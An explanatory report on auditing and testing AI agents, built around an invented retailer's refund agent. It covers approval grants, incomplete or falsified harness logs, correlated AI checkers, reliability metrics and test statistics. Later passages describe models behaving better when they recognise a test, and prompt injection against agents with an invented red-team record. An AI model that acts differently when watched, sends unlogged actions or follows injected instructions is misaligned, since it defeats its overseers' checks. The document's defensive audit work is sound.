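The claim can be audited if it is rewritten to refer to March 2026 and version 3 of a policy called P-7. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm must be covered by a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and include a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

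The new claim is narrower than the firm's original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the body of a message without breaking P-7. It also lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient. A buyer should ask to see both versions, because the differences are risks the audit will not cover.

Suppose the auditor first receives only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent write to any outside address. The auditor cannot yet tell whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration does not record what the agent sent.

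Next the auditor examines one email for which all three logs are available. The agent's log lists a grant. The server recorded a user approving that grant for the same recipient and attachment, and four seconds later the gateway delivered a file with the matching hash. This email complied with the policy, but the auditor still has to find the same match for each remaining email to confirm the claim about March.

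Another email went to a press contact, and the gateway confirms the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation that someone clicked in the chat window, but the confirmation doesn't identify a grant, and the server's complete log has no matching one. The user may well have intended the click as approval, but P-7 requires a grant, so this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

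The agent's log contains no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. A grant may still have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor calls the email undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

In the final case, the agent's signed log passes every verification check and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. No grant covers the fourth email, so sending it would be a violation by the agent, but neither record shows who sent it. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could have determined whether the agent sent the email.

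### Conditions that agents add

Auditors have always looked for missing entries and forged approvals. Agents make both harder to detect, because an agent's own software often writes the only record of the agent's actions and of who approved them. Zhao and colleagues therefore add three conditions that the evidence must meet before a claim can count as supported.

To check a claim that an agent took only approved actions, an auditor needs an independent record of every action. Suppose the agent's log shows two emails, both properly approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third, unapproved email and not logged it. The log is identical in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must judge the claim "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if there was a third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't. A record written by someone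 else, such as the log of a gateway that all mail has to pass through, would have shown the third email.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. That software, called the harness, runs the agent, calls its tools and logs the run. (A language model did the review, and a model from another vendor also found none.) Harnesses can lose log entries even when nobody tampers with the log. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, its records lacked tool calls, either for this reason or because it had rejected a call's arguments.

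**An approval should be tied to the details of the action.** An approval for a €250 refund should not cover a payment of €2,500, or a payment of €250 to someone else. The record must therefore show that a person approved the exact details of the action before the agent acted. A system outside the agent's control must have written the record.

In *AI-Auth*, a draft internet standard, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) propose that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from an authorisation server. They also describe transaction tokens, short-lived permissions that work for one transaction and become invalid if anyone changes its details, including the amount. The Internet Engineering Task Force has since replaced the draft with a working-group version, according to its *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* status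 page. These proposals are not legally binding, and even a perfect grant cannot show that the approver understood what they were approving.

**A log's completeness needs a separate check from tamper-proofing.** Vendors often offer "tamper-proof logs" as audit evidence. These are usually hash chains, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. If an outside party holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, nobody can change the recorded entries without detection. But the chain protects only what the software wrote down. It will still verify if the harness never logged an email, or logged one that never existed.

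Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check. Careful reading is not reliable either. When the researchers altered other records in one place each, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms noticed 49% of the alterations, and panels of three human readers, voting by majority, noticed 37%.

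Checking against a second record worked much better. The researchers recorded the traffic between harness and model, and the programs the harness ran, from outside the harness. They then compared this record with the harness's own log in both directions. With all the rules fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries flagged none of 84 unaltered records. In an earlier round, using the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, that check wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records, so the method needs careful fitting to each log format. The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and whoever runs the outside log could still rewrite it. To address this for the 84 unaltered runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the outside log exactly.

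A record can also be genuine but incomplete because someone collected only part of it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a monitoring company that fingerprinted web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only the beginning of the page. A fingerprint made that way would be correct only for the part the software read. The invented retailer could make the same mistake by exporting its November requests with a tool that stops at 10,000 rows. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the collection finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded and why.

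### The refund claim, rewritten

The invented retailer tells its insurer that "a person approves every refund above €200". Under this wording, the agent could pay a €390 refund without approval by splitting it into two payments of €195. It is also unclear whether approval must come before payment. An auditable version could look like this.

| Element | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 4: before the agent pays more than €200, a signed-in member of staff approves the order number, the payee's account and the exact amount. Payments on the same order within 30 days count as one refund. |
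| Actions and period | Every refund the agent paid from 1 to 30 November 2026, by any payment method, with earlier payments on the same orders where the 30-day rule needs them |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent); approval log (a system run by the finance department); payment record (the payment provider, which sends it directly to the auditor) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if any refund above €200 lacks a matching earlier approval in a complete approval log. Supported if the payment record is complete and every such refund has its own match. Otherwise undecidable, with the missing record named. |
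| Out of reach | Whether the approver read the case, and whether the customer was owed the money |

The agent needs its own account with the payment provider. If it shares one with the staff, the auditor will have trouble telling which payments the agent made and which the staff made.

Suppose the payment record lists 412 refunds above €200, and 409 of them match an earlier approval. Of the other three, one payment of €240 has an approval for €204, probably a typing error. Another was approved an hour after the payment. The third was made on a night for which the approval log is missing, so it can't be checked. The first two are small slips, but they contradict the claim that every refund above €200 matched an earlier approval.

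An accountant might well be more lenient. ISAE 3000 requires accountants to consider materiality, broadly whether an error is large or important enough to affect the decisions of the report's users. Two late or mistyped approvals in 412 might not be material. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave materiality out, so under their rules a single exception makes a claim about "every" case false. That strictness seems useful to me because it encourages precise wording, but a company that wants some tolerance should write it into the claim.

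If the retailer instead claimed that at least 99% of refunds above €200 had prior approval, 409 out of 412 would be enough to support the claim, whatever happened on the missing night.

They also leave out sampling, which accountants use routinely. The retailer doesn't need it for this claim, because a short program can compare all 412 payments with the approval log. It does need sampling for claims that require someone to read and judge each case, such as the claim that the agent refunded only customers who were owed money. A sample can't show that such a claim holds in every case. If a reviewer reads 300 random decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), or 200 of the month's 20,000 requests.

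### Who does the checking

ISAE 3000 also requires the accountant to be independent. This mostly concerns financial and personal ties to the client, such as shareholdings, family relationships, large fees and earlier employment. Zhao and colleagues set the auditor's independence aside. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that the traditional test is too narrow for AI agents, partly because auditors now use agents themselves. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions.

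| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same reporting line | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
| Do auditor and agent share AI components? | Same model, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | Different model version, but some shared tools, filters or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared learned component, and a separate route to the data |
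| Could someone have altered the evidence? | The agent's own account | Logs that the provider controls | Signed records with an outside witness | Records from protected hardware that proves which code ran |

The question about shared components is the least familiar. It matters because agents built on the same model tend to fail together, like the refund agent and its checker in the earlier example. Suppose each checker misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

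p² + ρp(1−p).

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. At a correlation of 1 it is 20%, because the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

Hiring more checkers helps less than one might expect. When n checkers all have the same correlation with one another, their average verdict is about as informative as that of

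n/(1+(n−1)ρ)

independent checkers. Five checkers at a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7, and no number of them can ever count as more than two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found correlations this high in a panel of nine AI judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but independent errors would almost never have coincided this way. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the judges came from seven model families, so buying from different vendors is only a partial remedy. They also caution that judging answers is a different task from auditing an agent.

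The formula for effective checkers does not give the chance that a whole panel misses a fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede this in response to a criticism by Taiko Toeda, who replicated their study. They consider reviewers who each miss 10% of faults and whose misses have a correlation of about 0.44. A panel of nine misses 4.64% of faults if there are some that no reviewer catches, but 0.94% if faults only vary in difficulty. Measurements on pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish these cases, so a company that relies on a panel has to test the panel as a whole.

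Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that a conventional internal audit would surface only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They calculated this figure from assumed parameters and did not measure it. In their imagined audit, a second agent from the same model family reads the provider's logs and reports to an internal team. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, so it catches 9.9% of the faults the first agent missed. They then assume that the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, which gives 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any testing that the human auditors do themselves, which may be most of the work in a real internal audit.

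### Is an audit only as good as its weakest grade?

Ghanem and Al-Bander set an audit's overall grade at the lowest of its three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator scores 3 for control, but the audit scores 0 overall if that auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events. They argue that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. A captured auditor will approve any report, a checker with the agent's blind spots will miss the same faults, and altered records can be made to support any account.

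This argument is convincing when someone is trying to cheat. It is less convincing for honest mistakes, which probably matter more to a retailer checking its own refund agent. In the paper's model, the chance of discovering a fault that leaves a usable record is the chance that the checker catches it multiplied by the chance that the team reports it. Improving either one therefore raises the chance of discovery, even if it was not the weaker of the two.

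The grades are also not on a common scale, so a 2 for control isn't necessarily equal to a 2 for evidence. Splitting one level into two would change the overall grade of some audits even though the audits themselves were the same. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this. In their own model, an internal team with different AI components and excellent records (grades 1, 3 and 3) catches and reports 51.6% of the faults it is worst at finding. An audit with a 2 on every question catches and reports 45.8% of its own, yet the weakest-link rule ranks it higher. These figures also rest on assumptions, but they are enough to show that the rule can misrank audits even on its authors' terms.

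In a comparison across all 64 combinations of grades, averaging the grades gave an audit too much credit in 92.2% of combinations, taking the lowest grade did so in 26.6%, and multiplying the grades did so in 15.6%. However, multiplying gave too little credit more often. These results make a good case against averaging, but a much weaker one for choosing the lowest grade over other cautious rules. The main advantage of using the lowest grade is that it directs attention to the worst result.

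The refund claim also shows that the scoring can underrate good evidence. Suppose the invented retailer pays an outside accountant to run a simple matching program on a payment record that comes straight from the payment provider. The audit scores 2 for control and 3 for shared components, since the program contains no AI. But the payment record has no cryptographic signature or outside witness, so it scores 1 at best for evidence, no better than a log on the agent vendor's own server. The audit as a whole gets a 1, even though the record is good evidence for this claim because the retailer cannot alter the payment provider's copy.

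It makes more sense to publish all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander also require, and to interpret them in light of the particular claim. To check the €200 limit, the retailer mainly needs a payment record that it cannot edit and a program that can match two lists. Deciding whether customers were owed their refunds takes judgement, and a second agent on the same model is a poor checker of those decisions, even if an outside firm runs it. The retailer would learn more by having staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the agent's decisions.

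## Performance tests

Rechecking old decisions shows the hypothetical retailer how its refund agent has already behaved. A performance test provides evidence before the agent has paid any refunds and can include requests that no customer has sent yet.

Vendors often offer a benchmark score instead. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in everyday use, defines a benchmark as a test for comparing systems with one another or with a standard. A performance evaluation tests whether one system is good enough for one job. A benchmark can help the retailer choose between two language models, but it tests them on another company's refund policy, so the retailer can't infer its own error rate from the score.

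In August, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft method for building such evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also called AI 200-2. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. It prescribes no standard set of tests. An organisation states what it wants to know, builds tests to find out, runs them, and then questions what the results mean. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, suggests that anyone relying on the results should also ask what the organisation didn't test.

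### A test for the refund agent

The invented retailer wants to know how often its agent would decide ordinary requests wrongly under version 4 of its refund policy. It draws 1,000 requests at random from the past three months. Two members of staff decide each one without seeing the agent's answer, and a third settles disagreements. If the staff still can't agree, the policy is unclear and the retailer should fix it before attributing errors to the agent.

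A random sample will contain few unusual cases, such as gifts returned by the recipient. The retailer therefore builds a set of these cases and reports their results separately, because mixing them in would distort the estimate for ordinary requests.

Next the retailer lists the actions that the agent must never take:

- paying more than €200 without approval, including in instalments
- paying an account other than the one that paid for the order
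- disclosing one customer's details to another
- promising a refund that the policy does not allow

The scoring rule compares the final state of a test copy of the payment system with the staff's answer. A decision is correct if the outcome, amount and payee all match and the agent took no forbidden action. The agent gets no credit for telling the customer that the money is on its way if no payment exists.

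The rule must also cover requests that the agent passes to staff. Pan and colleagues argue that an AI system behaves reliably when it notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a human. But an agent that passed on every request would never be wrong and would save no work. The retailer therefore counts a referral as correct only if its staff had marked the request as needing one, and it sets a limit on other referrals.

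Finally, the retailer runs each request five times and sets its pass thresholds before the first run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends setting minimum results in advance, and keeping the measures separate so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another. It further recommends counting prohibited actions that the agent attempted but another control blocked. If the payment system stops a €900 payment, the retailer loses no money but learns that the agent will attempt prohibited payments.

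| Measure | Threshold (invented) |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on the first run of the 1,000 random requests | At most 4 |
| Random requests decided correctly on all five runs | At least 97% |
| Forbidden actions, attempted or completed, on any run | None |
| Unnecessary referrals to staff on the first run | At most 5% |

Hostile messages and deliberate tool failures need tests of their own, since a sample of ordinary requests will contain few of either.

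### Two agents with the same score

Repeated runs can distinguish between agents with the same average score. Suppose two agents both average 90%. Agent A always fails the same 10% of tasks and always succeeds at the rest, while agent B has a 10% chance of failing each task.

One measure of the difference is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, that task scores

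(2p−1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 on every task. Agent B has p = 0.9 everywhere, so it scores 0.8² = 0.64.

| Invented agents | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Chance of eight successes in eight runs of a randomly chosen task | 90% | 43% |
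| Chance that the majority of three runs is right | 90% | 97% |

Agent A is easier to manage if the retailer can work out which tasks it fails. If they all involve orders that arrived in two parcels, for example, staff can take over those orders. Agent B's failures don't fall into any such group, and it may give different answers to two customers with identical cases.

However, majority voting can reduce agent B's errors, while it does nothing for agent A's. If the retailer has agent B decide each request three times and acts on the majority decision, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, provided the errors are independent from run to run. The vote has to come before payment, because repeating the whole task would pay the customer again.

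A high consistency score therefore doesn't show that an agent performs well, since an agent that wrongly refused every refund would also score 1. The score also depends on the number of runs. With one run per task, every agent scores 1, and with five runs agent B would score about 0.71 on average instead of its true 0.64. A buyer can't fairly compare consistency scores from different numbers of runs.

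### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed this measure of outcome consistency as one of twelve. It groups the measures into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs. Robustness is whether it copes with changes in wording, data formats and tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety concerns how often it breaks rules and how bad the consequences are. All twelve measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

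| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p−1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's action sequence into another's, divided by the length of the longer sequence |
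| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools sometimes fail, divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | The same ratio after rewording the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, across groups of tasks with similar confidence |
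| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

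Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every request and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The Brier score reflects both properties.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety. Outcomes, actions and resources count equally towards consistency, and the Brier score is the only measure of predictability.

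The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

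The researchers ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the random sampling that varies its answers. They also reworded each task five ways to imitate hurried typing, changed data formats, and made tools fail at random. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model, GPT-4o, checked the transcript for rule violations.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but reliability improved much less. It made moderate gains on τ-bench and barely moved on GAIA. The dimensions also improved unevenly:

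- Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Most models coped well with faults and format changes. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA.
- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
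- Recent models broke far fewer rules. On τ-bench the commonest violation was a wrong charge or refund, in every model.

On τ-bench, the closer match to the invented retailer's business, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This matters if the retailer hopes to send requests to staff whenever its agent is unsure.

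Princeton University's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, lists 79.5% accuracy and 0.89 reliability on one benchmark, and 62.8% and 0.79 on the other. The reliability score is an average that obscures large differences between its components. Robustness is at least 0.95 on both benchmarks, but consistency is 0.84 on one and 0.61 on the other. Because the score combines different kinds of measurements, a reliability of 0.79 doesn't mean that the agent fails 21% of the time. Those measurements include the order of actions and the cost of each run, which a retailer may not care about if the refund is right.

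The high scores for handling faults deserve some scepticism. Rabanser and colleagues set a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call, but in their published pseudocode the test software then retries the call up to three times. By that code, an error reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls. They also caution that they used only two benchmarks and one agent design for each.

### Newer models

Later studies cover models that the Princeton researchers didn't test, and the best of these models look more consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times each on 467 tasks that involve long chains of calls to other software. Every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share that a model solved on all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86%. For the most capable models, this all-five score was only 2 to 4 percentage points below their average score, while for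 GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, it was 26 points below.

Results on business workflows were less reassuring. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 workflows 20 times each and estimated the chance that a model would complete a randomly chosen task 20 times out of 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with 47.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on this stricter measure, at 46.9%. It was therefore mostly like agent A, because a model with a 58.3% chance of success on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Kimi-K3 was closer to agent B. It completed 94% of the tasks at least once but had only a 17.6% chance of 20 successes out of 20.

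*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding test from November, shows the same trade-off between two leading models. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, but consistency matters more for a refund agent because it gets only one attempt.

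Errors like agent A's also occur in practice. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. In one of its three categories, 11 of the agents failed at least one attempt at every task, and the same failures recurred.

Given these results, Rabanser and colleagues' description of reliability as an "industry-wide plateau" looks too strong for late 2026. Their more basic finding, that rankings by average success and by repeated success differ, still holds. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the researchers urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its separate guidance on automated benchmarks. A buyer can ask the vendor for the results of every run.

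A single saved run can be misleading. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of them every time. When a run recorded as a success is repeated, the score can only stay the same or fall, so a vendor that publishes its best run will tend to overstate the performance a customer gets.

### How many tests are enough

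If an agent makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Testing 300 decisions without finding an error does not rule out an error rate of about 1%, or 200 wrong refunds a month. An agent with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors in 300 tests.

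| Errors found | Independent tests | 95% upper bound | Wrong refunds a month at that rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% | 310 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 180 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

The retailer's limit is four errors in 1,000 because a fifth would push the upper bound above 1%. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail the test slightly more often than it passed, even though its rate is below 1%. An agent with a rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. To show an error rate below 1%, a retailer therefore needs either an agent that is much better than that or a larger test.

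Performance tests are impractical for very rare errors. Showing that the agent makes at most one wrong refund a month would take about 60,000 error-free tests, the equivalent of three months of real requests. For errors that rare, the retailer has to rely on controls such as the €200 limit.

The tests must also be independent, which repeated runs of the same request are not. Running 60 requests five times gives 300 results, but for agent A the last four runs of each request would add nothing. The correction is the same as the one for AI checkers that share blind spots. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.78 between scores on repeated runs of the same task for the Claude Sonnet agent. At that correlation, five runs of one request are equivalent to about 1.2 independent tests, and the 300 results to about 73. If there were no errors, the upper bound on the error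 rate would then be near 4%, or 800 wrong refunds a month. This correction is rough because the correlation for refunds could well differ. The retailer avoids the problem by estimating the error rate from only the first run of each request and using the other four to measure consistency.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* also accounts for this by resampling whole tasks, keeping the 20 runs of each task together. For GPT-5.2, this gives an average success rate of 46.3%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. Treating the 10,140 runs as independent would have given a margin of about 1 point, which is far too narrow.

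NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, according to the trade site Executive Gov. The retailer needs to estimate the second, with its wider margin of error, because it cares about next month's requests rather than the 1,000 in its test.

### Severity

In an error rate, a 50-cent rounding mistake counts as much as a €200 payment to a stranger. Suppose two agents make the same number of payments each month. One overpays by €5 in 200 of them, and the other sends €200 to someone who was owed nothing in 20 of them. The second agent's error rate is a tenth of the first's, but it loses four times as much money (€4,000 against €1,000).

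Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for this reason. An agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would get a good average. They calculate a separate safety score as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity.

This is better than averaging safety with everything else, but it is still an average. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. The weights also depend on the severity cutoffs. The AI judge's instructions place leaks of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale and label that range "high", but the formula counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as "medium".

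The invented retailer should therefore report a count for each level of severity, the largest single loss, and every forbidden action individually. It should define the levels itself, in money where it can. Leaking an address has no obvious price, so it belongs on the list of forbidden actions, where a single case fails the test.

A company can also tolerate more unreliability if a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The retailer's agent acts alone on every refund up to €200.

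### What weakens a test result

Test tasks are often tidier than real work. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that added hazards to the agent's surroundings. The success rate of the five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, and GPT-6 Astra moved from fifth place to first. Extra attempts rarely made up the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in a single attempt but only 44% of the hazardous ones in the best of four.

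The remedy is to draw tasks from the company's own records, including requests with spelling mistakes and missing order numbers. Old requests don't fully solve the problem, because they don't capture how customers will react to what the agent writes. The retailer could also run the agent alongside its staff for a few weeks, letting it propose refunds but not pay them. Marks reports that NIST's draft likewise recommends several complementary methods, including testing in real conditions.

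Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that models scored much better on the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench than on the full set of 50. Calibration also improved, because a faulty key makes an agent that is confidently right look overconfident. Having two people decide every case independently, as the invented retailer does, should catch most such errors.

Language models often grade automated evaluations, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes as increasingly central to comparing AI systems. These evaluations are cheap and scale well, but even a fairly good grader can distort the measured error rate when the true rate is low.

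Suppose the invented refund agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 requests, and the AI judge catches 80% of errors but wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions. It will flag about 28 requests, of which only 8 are real errors, so the agent appears to have an error rate of 2.8% when the true rate is 1%. If the retailer knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the figure:

true error rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

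Here that gives (0.028 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1%. But when errors are rare, a small mistake in the false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the retailer had put the false alarm rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, it would have calculated an error rate of about 0.4%.

Using the judge as a filter is safer. Staff can read all 28 flagged cases, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors the judge misses. Adding more AI judges helps less than it seems to. The nine judges in Kohli's panel were worth about two independent ones. The retailer doesn't need a judge for amounts and payees, since an ordinary program can compare them with the key.

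Public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, and an agent with web access can sometimes look up the answers. Either way, the score partly reflects memorised or looked-up answers. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that in July NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will start with models that process images as well as text, so it won't help a retailer much for now.

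The invented retailer has a simpler remedy, because its past requests were never public. It should keep the test set from its vendor, check whether the vendor trains on customer conversations, and draw new requests for each round of testing. Keeping the test set secret also makes it harder for the vendor to tune the agent to the test. NIST warns about this in its draft under the name Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

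Performance tests may not show how a model behaves in real use, because models can sometimes tell the two apart and may behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best model did clearly better than chance, though not as well as people. Recognising a test affects the result only if the model then changes its behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied covert rule-breaking and found that models broke rules less when they believed they were in a test.

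Those experiments set up conflicts that refund agents rarely face, so the effect on an ordinary refund test may be small. It matters most for the forbidden actions, because an agent that recognises the test could avoid them there and still take them in real use. The retailer can make the test harder to spot by using real messages, plausible order numbers, and the same instructions and tools as in live operation, but it can't be sure that this works. A better check is to compare the test's error rate with the rate in a random sample of live decisions, graded by the same staff under the same rules. If the live rate is clearly higher, the retailer should trust it over the test, whether the agent recognised the test or customers' requests have changed.

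The retailer needs to repeat the tests after any change of model or instructions. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers also use test scores as an input to pricing while loss data remain scarce.

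## Adversarial tests and fault injection

An agent that handles ordinary requests well may still fail when someone tries to trick it. Suppose one message in 100,000 would get the invented refund agent to pay a refund that the policy forbids. A test on 1,000 random requests will almost certainly include no such message. If these messages only turned up by chance, the retailer would pay one forbidden refund every five months, but an attacker who finds one that works can send it every day.

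Agents are exposed to prompt injection because they read material that outsiders write. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, explains that an agent's language model generally receives the developer's instructions and the outside material as one input. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation. The hypothetical refund agent reads customers' messages, and perhaps couriers' notes and photos of damaged goods, and any of these could contain a hostile instruction.

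*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent has to ignore hostile text and still use the material around it to finish the user's task. Refusing to continue is therefore a poor defence, and a test should count both the attacks that succeed and the legitimate requests the agent completes while under attack.

### The record of a red-team exercise

Red teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail. The claim "Experts red-teamed our agent" is as vague as "our agent is safe", because it leaves out what they attacked and how hard they tried. A usable record might look like this.

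| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent, release 7, with its model version, instructions and input filter, connected to a copy of the payment system with the same permissions as the live one |
| Testers | Four people for ten working days. They could read the agent's instructions, watch its tool calls, and write customer messages and courier notes. |
| Brief | Full text attached |
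| Breach | The agent attempts a forbidden action, even if another control blocks it |
| Attempts and successes | 3,200 attempts using 14 techniques; nine breaches, all from two techniques |
| Severity | Six blocked payments above €200; three completed payments of up to €180 to an account that had not paid for the order |
| Fixes | The payment system now pays only the account that paid for the order; the vendor updated the input filter |
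| Retest | Each of the nine successful messages sent 20 times, then 5,000 new attempts; no breach |

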